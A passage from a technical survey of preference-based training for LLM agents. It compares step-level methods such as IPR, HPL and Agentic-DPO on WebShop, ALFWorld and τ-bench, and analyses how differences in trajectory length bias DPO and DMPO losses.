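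Song and colleagues suggest that the step pairs did worse because they were badly labelled, since a single final reward is a poor measure of one action. For example, the student might follow the teacher's search, open a different listing for a suitable red mug, and then forget to select the colour. The reward would be low, so opening that listing would be wrongly labelled as the mistake. WebShop also suits whole trajectories, since its expert trajectories are short and contain few good steps that could be mislabelled this way. The test is therefore good evidence against using badly labelled step pairs, but weak evidence about well-labelled ones.

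### Estimating what each step is worth

Three months later, a team that included Song kept the idea and changed the labels. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, judged each action by several continuations instead of one. Their method, IPR, works as follows:

1. Replay a GPT-4 trajectory up to some step. Let the student choose the next action and finish the task.
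2. Starting just after the teacher's action, have the SFT student finish the task five times, and average the final rewards. Do the same starting just after the student's action.
3. Count the student's action as a mistake only if its average is lower by more than a set threshold and the student's own attempt also ended with a lower reward.
4. Prefer the rest of the teacher's trajectory to the rest of the student's.

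The pairs start at the disputed action and include everything after it, so this "step-level" training compares the rest of each trajectory from that action onward, not single steps. The loss also includes whole-trajectory pairs and an SFT term.

With Llama-2-7B as the student, IPR scored 71.3 on WebShop and ETO scored 67.4. On InterCodeSQL, where an agent queries a database, the scores were 61.3 and 57.2, and on ALFWorld IPR led by about two points. Removing the step pairs lowered the WebShop score to 66.4, while removing the whole-trajectory pairs lowered it only to 70.2. IPR scored 63.6 on WebShop after one round and took four rounds to reach 71.3. Training with IPR took three times as long as with ETO. To reduce the number of rollouts, Xiong and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict the averages, but the WebShop score with this model was only 68.9.

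IPR's advantage over ETO has varied in later comparisons. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, IPR scored 44.6 on GAIA and ETO scored 38.9. But Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, found almost no difference with Qwen2.5-7B. IPR averaged 63.8 across three agent benchmarks and ETO averaged 63.5, a gap within the variation between runs.

### Comparing groups of steps

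Gao and colleagues argue that single steps are often the wrong unit to compare, because an estimate from five rollouts is noisy and some actions are useful only in combination. For example, to fetch an apple from a fridge, a household agent must walk to the fridge, open it and take the apple. Their method, hierarchical preference learning (HPL), therefore adds pairs of action groups to the two kinds of pair that IPR uses.

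HPL cuts each of GPT-4o's trajectories into groups of steps. The student then generates a competing group with the same number of steps from the same starting point. As in IPR, HPL estimates the value of each group using five rollouts from where it ends. The simplest of several cutting methods tested divided every trajectory into three equal parts. Another cut wherever the student was unusually uncertain about its next action, and a third had GPT-4o mark the subtasks.

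Training then moves from easy pairs to hard ones. HPL sorts the pairs into a three-by-three grid by group length and by the gap between the two groups' estimated rewards. Pairs with short groups and a large reward gap are easy, because the task is simple and the student's version is clearly worse. Training starts with only those pairs, then adds the two neighbouring cells, and finally uses all nine cells.

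The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three runs. The last column also includes success rates for WebShop and InterCodeSQL, which the table omits.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, unseen tasks | WebShop reward | InterCodeSQL reward | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 67.6 | 73.6 | 60.6 | 66.7 | 60.9 |
| ETO | 72.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 68.3 | 63.5 |
| IPR | 73.1 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 68.9 | 63.8 |
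| HPL, three equal parts | 78.3 | 78.9 | 62.1 | 69.6 | 65.2 |
| HPL, GPT-4o's subtasks | 82.6 | 84.1 | 63.0 | 70.4 | 67.3 |

Most of HPL's gain is on ALFWorld, where tasks can run to 30 turns and divide naturally into subtasks. On WebShop, with a limit of 10 turns, HPL is only about a point ahead. In a separate test, training on all the pairs at once instead of in order lowered the overall average from 67.8 to 65.3. Removing the group pairs hurt performance more than removing either of the other two kinds.

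Gao and colleagues also offer a proof that groups of a suitable length make the loss less noisy while adding at most a small bias $\epsilon$. The length is

$$k = \left\lceil \log_\gamma \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}{2\beta R_{\max}} \right\rceil,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In these benchmarks the reward arrives only at the end, so $\gamma$ should be close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, a maximum reward of 1 and the $\beta$ of 0.3 used in the experiments, $k$ comes to 637 steps. The proof requires groups shorter than the trajectory, so it doesn't cover a 30-turn task, and the case for groups rests on the experiments.

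The rollouts take a lot of computation. For ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter student, generating the data took about 30,000 model calls for ETO, 750,000 for IPR's step pairs and roughly 200,000 for HPL's groups. The full HPL loss also includes the step pairs, so groups save computation only if the developer leaves those pairs out.

### Comparing actions without running them

In July 2026, Chen and Yuille removed the rollouts altogether. Agentic-DPO compares one action by the teacher with one by the student and never carries out the student's action:

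1. Fine-tune the student on the teacher's trajectories with SFT, and freeze a copy as the reference model.
2. Take a state from a teacher trajectory, meaning the instruction and everything that happened before the teacher's next action. Sample four possible next actions from the student.
3. Discard actions that the software cannot parse and actions equivalent to the teacher's, such as a call to the same tool with the same arguments. If none remain, skip this state for now.
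4. Reject the remaining action to which the student gives the highest probability, and prefer the teacher's.
5. Train the student on these pairs, then return to step 2 with the updated student.

On the mug's product page, the teacher selects red. The student's four samples might be "select red" twice, "back to results" and "buy now". If "back to results" is the more likely of the two that differ from the teacher's action, it becomes the rejected action. The loss is the DPO loss on the teacher's action and the rejected action, instead of on whole trajectories, plus an SFT term on the teacher's action with weight 0.5. $\beta$ is smaller for longer actions. Both actions follow the same history, so the loss doesn't penalize any other step.

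The two actions may still differ in form as well as substance, for example if the teacher favours a certain layout. To keep the student from learning the layout, Chen and Yuille rewrite each pair in one of four formats, chosen at random. The formats vary the syntax of the tool call, the names of the tools, or both. A call to "find_user_id_by_name_zip" might become "lookup_customer_by_name_zip", with the same customer details and the tool renamed in the list of tools. Some examples also insert an earlier wrong call and its error message into the history, so that the student practises choosing the right action after a mistake.

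#### Results on retail tasks

The table gives success rates on τ-bench retail for three sizes of Qwen3.5, averaged over three runs.

| Method | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 |
| SFT with several formats | 22.1 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| DFT, a reweighted form of SFT | 25.4 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| ETO | 28.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 |
| GRPO | 32.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 |

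At 9 billion parameters, ETO scored slightly below SFT, but its runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. With the two smaller students, ETO clearly beat SFT. This is evidence that whole-trajectory training can be unstable, rather than that it fails in general. Agentic-DPO scored highest at every size. At 9B, its lead over GRPO, the online reinforcement learning method, was within the variation between runs, but its training steps were much faster. An Agentic-DPO step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long because it needed new multi-turn rollouts.

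DFT reached 33.0 with the largest student without using any rejected actions, so making better use of the teacher's actions can by itself provide more than half of the improvement over plain SFT. Chen and Yuille took their expert actions from existing datasets, so their results test the training recipe more than any particular teacher. They trained on released retail trajectories and tested on released retail tasks, but did not describe a split between the two. Because all the methods used the same data, their ranking is more informative than their absolute scores.

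#### Which parts matter

Agentic-DPO fails without the initial SFT and does worse without the SFT term in its loss. On StableToolBench, the 2-billion-parameter student already scored 83.4% after SFT with several formats. Preference training raised that score by 7.5 points with the SFT term but lowered it by about 11 without it. According to Chen and Yuille, when preference training begins, the contrast pushes the model about a tenth as strongly as the SFT term does. Some of the improvement may therefore come from further training on the teacher's actions.

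Varying the formats mainly protects the student against changes in how the task looks. When the researchers altered the test prompts, for instance by shuffling arguments, adding irrelevant tools or removing descriptions, the full method's score dropped 5.4 points, from 90.9% to 85.5%. Without format variation, it dropped 11.4 points, from 88.0% to 76.6%. The benefit extended beyond the training formats, since the student scored 86.9% on seven kinds of alteration it had not seen in training.

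With a quarter of the teacher's trajectories, the method performed as well as SFT with several formats did on all of them. Sampling more than four actions per state added little. But the method can only build pairs at states the teacher visited, so the pairs don't cover situations that the student's own mistakes create.

### When the student's action was also right

An action that differs from the teacher's is often no worse, but step pairs mark it as the rejected choice. For example, the results page for "red mug" may list three suitable mugs, and a shop assistant can look up an order before or after checking the customer's address. A pair that rejects one of these choices trains the student to avoid a correct action.

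Agentic-DPO is the most prone to this error because its filter removes only actions equivalent to the teacher's. Opening another listing for an equally good mug counts as different, so it can become the rejected action. The error may become more common as the student improves. Suppose the student picks the teacher's action 60% of the time, another correct action 10% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. A quarter of the actions that differ from the teacher's are then correct. If training changes these shares to 80%, 10% and 10%, half of the differing actions are correct. On StableToolBench, the 9-billion-parameter student peaked after a single round of new pairs, which would fit this pattern. Chen and Yuille suggest a different explanation, that a larger student's first mistakes are already the most instructive.

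Rejecting a valid action often does little harm. If the student learns to open the teacher's listing rather than an equally good one, it still buys a red mug. The harm is greater when the teacher's choice is unavailable or when the student generalises from the rejection, such as by learning not to check an address first. Mind2Web, where Agentic-DPO raised the 9B student's score from 45.6% to 64.4%, can't detect this harm because it compares each action with a recorded one, so it also counts valid alternatives as errors. τ-bench measures whether the whole task succeeds, and the gains there suggest that useful rejections outweigh mistaken ones.

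#### Checking with rollouts

IPR and HPL check both options by continuing from them, so a valid alternative can score well. But with only five continuations, an action can score worse by chance. If two actions are equally good and each leads to success half the time, the student's action will have the lower average in 38% of comparisons. Xiong and colleagues reduce this risk with their threshold. On ALFWorld, the student's average must be lower by more than 0.5, which would happen by chance in only about 5% of these comparisons, even before the second check on the student's own attempt.

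The threshold on WebShop was only 0.01. Xiong and colleagues tested their labels there against a hand-written scoring rule for individual pages and found that up to 82% of pairs were ordered correctly. But the test used a threshold of 0.35, which leaves out the closest comparisons, so the training labels may have been less accurate. HPL introduces the pairs with the smallest gaps last, after the student has learned from clearer ones, which limits the early influence of these pairs but doesn't correct their labels.

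*What Broke & Why* recommends a less resource-intensive check for web agents. An automatic guardrail passes or fails every action, and each preference pair combines a passing and a failing action from the same page state. A valid alternative action won't be used as the rejected one as long as the guardrail passes it.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses preference labels for individual steps without verifying them. It takes a better and a worse trajectory from the student's own rollouts and matches similar steps in order, based on the action, the tool and the agent's memory. The step from the better trajectory is always preferred, even if its counterpart was just as good. Adding these pairs to whole-trajectory DPO still raised a 7-billion-parameter agent's GAIA score from 21.3% to 36.2%. Matched steps often contain the same action. When they do, training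 raises and lowers the probability of that action by similar amounts, so the training signal comes mostly from the steps that differ. The training trajectories had at most three turns, so the result may not hold for longer ones.

#### Checking that the student can finish

*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* uses the strictest test of the preferred action. At each step of the student's failed trajectories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternatives and scores them and the student's action from 0 to 1. If the student's action scores below 0.45 and an alternative scores above 0.65, the student continues from that alternative by itself. The two actions are kept as a preference pair only if the student then completes the task, which shows that the alternative can work and that the student can follow it up.

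The resulting student answered 49.5% of 103 GAIA questions correctly, compared with 35.9% after SFT, 44.6% with IPR and 38.9% with ETO. DPO at every step, using Claude's scores without running the alternatives, also reached 38.9%. When the researchers kept their own selection of steps but skipped the final check, relying on Claude's judgment instead of verified pairs, the student scored 43.6%, even though it had 4,126 pairs to train on instead of 671. Even with the extra rollouts, building the data took about 168 million tokens beyond the student's initial attempts, compared with 141 million for scoring every step and 212 million for ETO, which had to generate complete teacher trajectories.

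Even this procedure tests only one action in the pair. The student's original action led to failure once and received a low score from Claude, but the mistake that caused the failure may have come later. Running the student several more times from its original action would show whether it could have succeeded from there, but this would require more rollouts.

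## What happens when the two trajectories differ in length?

The preferred mug trajectory has five steps and the rejected one has fifteen, so the two differ in length as well as quality. The DPO loss has no term for length, but length still affects training on such a pair in two ways. The student can learn to prefer short trajectories regardless of what happens in them. Also, because the loss sums log-probabilities over a whole trajectory, the longer one can account for most of the update.

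### Steps and tokens

Length can mean step count, the number of actions the agent takes, or token length, the amount of text it writes, including its reasoning but not the shop's pages. An agent that writes a long paragraph before each of three clicks uses few steps and many tokens. DPO sums over tokens, while several of the methods that correct for length in agents use step count.

*Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts at a household task from ALFWorld that differ in length by a similar ratio whether measured in turns or tokens. One attempt succeeded in 14 turns and 1,663 tokens. Another attempt by the same model failed after 50 turns and 6,446 tokens, which is 3.6 times as many turns and 3.9 times as many tokens.

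A teacher's and a student's step counts differ partly because failing often takes longer. A stuck student loops, retries, or runs until it reaches the turn limit. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three coding agents on two sets of software bugs and found that failed trajectories were longer on average in every case, by 12.6% to 82.5%. The agents' habits affected length even more, with SWE-agent usually taking two to three times as many steps as OpenHands. If the teacher and student have such different habits, the difference in length may be a poor indicator of which one succeeded.

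Failed trajectories can also be shorter than successful ones. In the hair-treatment purchase that Song and colleagues describe, the failed attempt took three actions and the successful one took four, because the student didn't select the product option. In one of their ScienceWorld examples, the task was to find an animal and put it in a box. After SFT, the student looked around twice, chose a finger painting, and failed in three actions. After ETO, it went outside, found a frog egg, and completed the task in seven.

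*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, found that larger models write longer replies, measured in tokens. Before filtering, the preferred reply was at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the chat pairs judged by a GPT model, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs where a large model's reply was preferred to a small one's by default. In the data for *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), however, the rejected replies were longer. The paper suggests that the weakest models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. Both results come from single replies, but because they differ, developers need to measure whether the preferred or rejected side is longer in their own data.

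### Learning length instead of quality

Suppose a student model is learning to shop online, and nearly every preferred trajectory is shorter than the rejected one it is paired with. Each extra step in a rejected trajectory is a point where the student kept going instead of finishing. Training makes those actions less likely, which leaves more probability for "buy now". The student can therefore lower its loss by buying sooner, without learning to check the item's colour.

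Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, show how easily preference training changes the length of a model's answers. They worked with reasoning models that answer maths questions, not with agents. They sampled 16 answers to each question, kept the questions on which all 16 were correct, and trained the model to prefer the shortest answer to the longest. Ordinary DPO cut the average answer on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 4,223 tokens to 2,823, while accuracy went from 92.2% to 92.0%. A loss designed to shorten answers cut the length by 52%, with accuracy at 91.4%, and needed only about 800 training examples.

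Hong and colleagues wanted shorter answers, but a model can also learn from length differences that nobody intended as a signal. *Olmo 3* reports that models trained on pairs in which the preferred reply is longer often become much wordier.

Agents trained on preference pairs can also become faster by wasting fewer steps, rather than by stopping early. Song and colleagues tracked how quickly their agents earned points in ScienceWorld, which awards partial credit for each subgoal. After ETO, the student reached higher scores in fewer steps than it had after SFT. On a few tasks it reached 100 points sooner than the oracle, the reference agent in the comparison. A student that had only learned to stop early would not have earned points sooner, so the training must have removed some wasted steps. But the paper illustrates this with individual tasks and gives average lengths only for the expert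 trajectories, so it is unclear whether the length gap in the pairs contributed to the speedup.

### Why the longer trajectory has more influence

The second effect comes from the DPO margin, which adds up the changes in log-probability over every token the agent wrote. If each step of the mug trajectories contains 100 tokens, the preferred trajectory has 500 and the rejected one 1,500. Raising the log-probability of every preferred token by 0.01 adds 0.5 to the margin when $\beta$ is 0.1. Lowering the log-probability of every rejected token by the same amount adds 1.5, so three quarters of the improvement comes from making the rejected trajectory less likely. This adds to DPO's tendency to lower the probability of the rejected item rather than raise that of the preferred one. If the preferred trajectory is longer, most of the improvement comes from making it more likely.

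The usual correction replaces each sum with an average. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, does this for single replies:

$$r(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\tau|} \Delta_i .$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in the log-probability of the $i$-th token relative to the reference model, and $|\tau|$ is the number of tokens. *Limite 1B* also sets $\beta$ to 5, since averages are much smaller than sums. In a 50-token reply, each token then has a weight of $5/50 = 0.1$, the same as it would have in a summed loss with $\beta = 0.1$.

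#### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this imbalance in agents, though they used GRPO rather than DPO. GRPO scores each attempt against its group's average. In their ALFWorld example, the failed attempt accounts for 79.5% of the total weight in the training objective if every token counts equally.

They tested two corrections, separately and together. One counts each trajectory's reward once when computing the group average, instead of once per step. The other gives each trajectory the same total weight in the loss, however many tokens it contains. The table shows the share of ALFWorld tasks completed at the end of training.

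| Correction | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Each reward counted once | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| Equal weight for each trajectory | 76.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 82.8 | 81.2 |

The first correction did serious damage on its own, and the mug task may show why. Suppose a group has two attempts, a success in 5 steps with reward 1 and a failure in 15 steps with reward 0. Counting rewards once per step gives an average of $5/20 = 0.25$, so the success is 0.75 above the average and the failure is 0.25 below it. The two attempts balance over their steps, because $5 \times 0.75$ and $15 \times 0.25$ are both 3.75. Counting each reward once moves the average to 0.5. The success then pushes upward with a total of $5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$, and the failure pushes downward with $15 \times 0.5 = 7.5$.

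*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) gives the general formula for this shift. If a share $q$ of the attempts succeed and failures are $\rho$ times as long as successes, counting rewards once per step lowers the average by

$$\frac{q(1-q)(\rho-1)}{q+(1-q)\rho}.$$

For $q = 0.5$ and $\rho = 3$, the drop is 0.25, as in the example.

Summed DPO resembles the damaging case because tokens in the preferred and rejected trajectories carry equal and opposite weights, and the rejected trajectory has more tokens. The comparison is loose, because GRPO keeps sampling new attempts while DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs against a reference model. Still, it suggests that partly correcting a length imbalance can be worse than leaving it alone.

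The benefit also depends on how strongly length is associated with failure. In a sample of WebShop attempts, failures and successes had almost the same number of tokens, while in four ALFWorld samples failures had between 1.1 and 8.8 times as many as successes. With both corrections, WebShop success rose from 65.6% to 70.3% for the smaller model and fell from 64.8% to 57.0% for the larger one. Each of these main results comes from a single run. In further runs with two random seeds, using both corrections again did better on ALFWorld.

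### The term that DMPO removes

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, found another length effect in the theory behind the loss. The standard derivation of DPO treats a whole trajectory as one item, so the normalizing term $Z(u)$ appears once for each trajectory and cancels, whatever their lengths. Direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO) instead assumes that each step has its own reward.

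DMPO also changes what the reference model constrains. Instead of limiting how far the student's choices drift in each state, it limits the drift in $d^\pi(s,a)$, which measures how often a model $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. Solving for the reward of one step gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)} + \beta \log Z,$$

where $Z$ is the same constant for every state and action. A trajectory's score is the sum of its step rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. (Here $t$ starts at 0, and the discount $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less.) Each step therefore brings its own $\beta \log Z$. For trajectories of $T_w$ and $T_l$ steps, subtracting one score from the other leaves

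$$\beta \log Z\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\gamma^t - \sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\gamma^t\right] = \beta \log Z \cdot \frac{\gamma^{T_l}-\gamma^{T_w}}{1-\gamma},$$

which approaches $\beta \log Z\,(T_w - T_l)$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\log Z = 1$, the leftover term for the mug trajectories is $0.1 \times (5 - 15) = -1$. If the two trajectories are otherwise equally good, the model should give a preference of 0.5, but it gives $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$, favoring the fifteen-step trajectory only because it has more steps.

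The value of $\log Z$ here is only illustrative, since it can't be computed in practice. If step rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\log Z$ lies between 0 and $1/\beta$, which is 10 here, so the term can never favour the shorter trajectory and could be much larger than in this example. The term matters much less when later steps are discounted heavily. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the leftover shrinks to about $-0.006$ and the preference returns to almost exactly 0.5.

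#### Dividing by length

DMPO divides each trajectory's score by $\sum_t \gamma^t$, the sum of its discount factors. Each trajectory then contributes one $\beta \log Z$ term, and the two terms cancel.

The remaining ratios of $d^\pi$ are easy to compute. The shop's responses cancel, as they do in DPO, and what remains at each step is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for all the actions up to that point. The first action therefore counts at every step, and the last action only once. Collecting the terms gives the DMPO loss for one pair:

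$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)} - \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}\right),$$

with the step weights

$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

For a trajectory of four steps and $\gamma = 0.5$, the weights are 1, 0.47, 0.20 and 0.07. They do not add up to one, and their total still grows with the number of steps. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the total is about $(T+1)/2$. The table shows the effect on the mug pair.

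| Discount $\gamma$ | Total weight, 5 steps | Total weight, 15 steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 2.00 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.79 | 6.11 | 2.2 |
| Close to 1 | 3 | 8 | 2.7 |

DMPO thus removes the $\log Z$ term for any discount factor $\gamma$, but the longer trajectory still dominates the update unless $\gamma$ is low. A low $\gamma$ gives late steps very little weight, even when they contain the main mistake. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the fifteenth step of the rejected trajectory, where the agent buys the wrong mug, has a weight of about 0.00003. DMPO also sums over the tokens within each step, so a step with long reasoning still counts for more than a short one.

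*SDPO* (2025), which trains agents for social dialogue, criticizes dividing by length as a heuristic without a rigorous proof. The division changes the meaning of a preference, because it compares average rewards per step instead of totals. If a correct purchase earns 1 at the end and $\gamma$ is close to 1, the average is 0.2 after five steps and 0.07 after fifteen. DMPO therefore assumes that the quicker of two successes is better. This assumption is often sensible, but it doesn't follow from the original objective. Shi and colleagues call DMPO a good approximation, since an agent's state includes its whole history and the theoretical optimum may be unattainable.

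#### What the experiments found

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on the same three environments that Song and colleagues used. The preferred trajectories came from experts and the rejected ones from the student after SFT. Many of the student's trajectories contained repeated actions or meaningless words. In a "noisy" setting, the researchers used these flawed trajectories as the rejected ones. The table gives the average rewards out of 100.

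| Test set | Llama-2-7B, DPO | Llama-2-7B, DMPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.1 | 66.6 | 63.7 | 64.3 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 60.1 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen tasks | 57.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 47.4 | 43.3 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| ALFWorld, unseen tasks | 54.0 | 55.0 | 88.3 | 88.8 |

DMPO scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons, but its average lead was only 0.6 points and several differences were within the variation between runs. In a "clean" setting without the noisy trajectories, DMPO with Llama-2 reached 70.1 on WebShop and 72.4 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 69.8 and 68.5 for ETO, which uses the DPO loss. Removing the noisy trajectories helped the DMPO student more than switching from DPO to DMPO had in the noisy setting.

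The most direct test of length used Mistral-7B on ScienceWorld. Shi and colleagues sorted the noisy rejected trajectories into three groups by maximum length, with the same number of pairs in each. As the rejected trajectories got longer, the student trained with DPO quickly got worse, while the one trained with DMPO largely kept its performance.

This is good evidence that long rejected trajectories can harm DPO, although longer noisy trajectories probably also contain more repetition, so the groups may differ in quality as well as length. It doesn't show which part of DMPO helps, because DMPO both divides by length and gives later steps less weight. On WebShop, Shi and colleagues found that noisy data worked best with a lower discount than clean data. At a low discount the $\log Z$ term is tiny even without the division, so DMPO may help mainly by ignoring the noisy later steps.

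### Matching, cutting, filtering and normalizing

Developers can change either the preference pairs or the loss. Changing the pairs can remove the correlation between being shorter and being preferred, but it leaves less training data. If developers change the loss instead, they keep every pair, but the correlation remains in the data.

| Remedy | Does length still reveal the preferred trajectory? | Does the longer one still have more influence? | Pairs lost |
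|---|---|---|---|
| Select pairs with equal step counts | Only through tokens | Only through tokens | Many |
| Cut both to segments with equal steps | Only through tokens | Only through tokens | Those without a usable starting point |
| Filter out large token gaps | Slightly | Slightly | Many on long tasks |
| Average over tokens | Yes | No | None |
| DMPO's step weights | Yes | Yes, unless the discount is low | None |
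| Smaller $\beta$ for longer actions | Yes | Yes, within each pair | None |

#### Changing the pairs

Contrastive preference learning and inverse preference learning are two earlier methods that, like DPO, train on preferences without a separate reward model. According to Shi and colleagues, both methods' losses apply only to trajectories with the same number of steps. This restriction avoids the problem that DMPO tries to solve, because any constant that every step contributes appears equally often on both sides. But a developer who used either method on the mug task would have to discard the pair of five- and fifteen-step trajectories or trim it to equal lengths.

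*SDPO* shortens the trajectories. It finds the turn where a dialogue went wrong and takes a segment with the same number of turns from the preferred and the rejected dialogue, so $Z$ cancels without any division. If the student's first mistake in the mug task came at step 3, the pair might consist of steps 3 to 5 from each trajectory. Training would then contrast the teacher's purchase with the start of the student's detour and leave out the wrong purchase at step 15. Hierarchical preference learning also uses step groups of equal length and makes the same trade-off.

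Search trees offer a similar option. *Towards Stepwise Domain Knowledge-Driven Reasoning Optimization and Reflection Improvement* (2025) builds preference pairs from a tree of partial solutions to reasoning problems, not agent tasks. When two solutions don't branch from the same point, it pairs them only if they have the same number of steps, so that depth can't reveal which one is preferred. It also notes that the model tends to write shorter and shorter steps unless their length is controlled. Equal step counts therefore don't guarantee equal token lengths.

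Comparing single actions instead of whole trajectories removes the difference in step count entirely, since each side has exactly one step. However, this can leave very little data. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* discards every failure on a task that the agent never completed, allows at most five pairs per task, and ended up with 161 pairs.

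Filtering discards pairs whose lengths differ too much and leaves the rest whole. *Olmo 3* removed chat pairs whose replies differed by more than 100 tokens, and applied the same limit to multi-turn conversations, where the two versions differed only in the last turn. The filter made the trained model's replies shorter and lowered its scores on maths benchmarks, where longer answers help. The developers still preferred the shorter replies in informal tests, and the filtered version also performed better after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The developers suspect that a concise 7-billion-parameter model made better use of that stage's limit of about 8,000 tokens per response.

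Limiting the difference in length to 100 tokens would not work for most agents. The two ALFWorld attempts that Zhang and colleagues describe differ by 4,783 tokens. A limit on the ratio of the two lengths would suit long tasks better, but it would still remove pairs in which the student got stuck.

#### Changing the loss

Averaging over tokens lets a developer keep pairs whose trajectories differ in length. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains agents to answer physics questions about videos, applies DPO to whole trajectories and normalizes the loss by length so that a long rejected trajectory cannot dominate the margin. It doesn't select pairs by length.

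Averaging also gives individual mistakes less weight in longer trajectories. If all steps have the same number of tokens, one step makes up a fifth of the preferred mug trajectory but only a fifteenth of the rejected one. The more steps the student takes before buying the wrong mug, the less that purchase counts toward the average.

Averaging can also create a reason to stop early. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) studied chat models trained with length-normalized losses and no reference model, and found that a model's average uncertainty per token tends to fall as a coherent reply gets longer. Training is meant to lower the average log-probability of rejected replies, and the model can do this by ending them sooner, without improving their content. *REFA* therefore penalizes the token that ends a reply, and the penalty is larger the further the reply falls short of the longest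 one for the same question. In an agent, the equivalent fault would be buying or giving up too soon. DPO's reference model may offset part of this effect, because it is also less certain about short replies, but these chat experiments don't test that.

Averaging does not always help, either. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) added it to a version of DPO that gives some tokens more weight than others, and the chat model's results on the MT-Bench and Arena-Hard benchmarks became significantly worse. According to the paper, dividing by length effectively lowers $\beta$, so a developer who switches to averages needs to tune $\beta$ again.

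Chen and Yuille take a middle course in Agentic-DPO, which compares single actions. They keep the sum but shrink $\beta$ according to the longer action in the pair:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{\max(|a^+|, |a^-|)^{0.5}}, \qquad \beta = 0.008,$$

where $|a^+|$ and $|a^-|$ are the token lengths of the teacher's and the student's actions. If both have 25 tokens, $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is 0.0016. If both have 100 tokens, it is 0.0008. Four times as many tokens then produce about twice the total weight instead of four times. This keeps pairs with long actions from drowning out pairs with short ones. Within a pair, however, both actions share one $\beta_{\text{eff}}$, so a 100-token reply still outweighs a 25-token tool call by four to one. The main ablations of Agentic-DPO do not test the scaling separately.

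### When length is the fault

For an agent, a difference in length is often part of the mistake. A student that moves back and forth between the results and the product pages fails because it doesn't stop, while one that buys the hair treatment without choosing the option fails because it stops too soon. Matching the trajectories' lengths treats the difference as a distraction, and in such pairs it can remove the behaviour that the training should correct.

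Matching trajectories by length also changes which tasks remain in the data. On ALFWorld, the failures that Zhang and colleagues collected commonly ran to the 50-turn limit, while Song and colleagues' expert trajectories averaged 10.1 turns. At these lengths, a rule that allowed a gap of at most five steps would discard nearly every task where the student got stuck. The remaining tasks would mostly be ones that the student failed quickly or finished with small errors. A student trained on them might learn little about escaping from a loop.

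Hong and colleagues object to treating length as a fault. Their reasoning models' longest answers were less accurate, but they argue that this is only a correlation, because models write more when a question is difficult for them. The objection is weaker within a preference pair, where both trajectories attempt the same task and the task's difficulty can't explain why one took ten more steps. But the task may be harder for the student than for the teacher, and the student's extra steps may then be a symptom of its trouble with the task rather than the cause.

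Several newer methods use length deliberately, but only after accounting for success. *PlanPO* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for agents, adjusts rewards for length only among successful attempts, treating length as a rough measure of good planning. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) trains agents that operate graphical interfaces, and warns that a general penalty on length may favour short failures over successes. It therefore handles failures separately, discouraging long, fruitless ones and preserving those that came close to success.

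On tasks where all the compared agents had the same outcome, this method shortened successful trajectories from 9.13 steps to 8.19 and failed ones from 29.87 to 26.72, relative to a baseline called REAL. Shorter successful trajectories are a clear gain in efficiency. Shorter failed ones save computation but don't make the agent more useful to the user.

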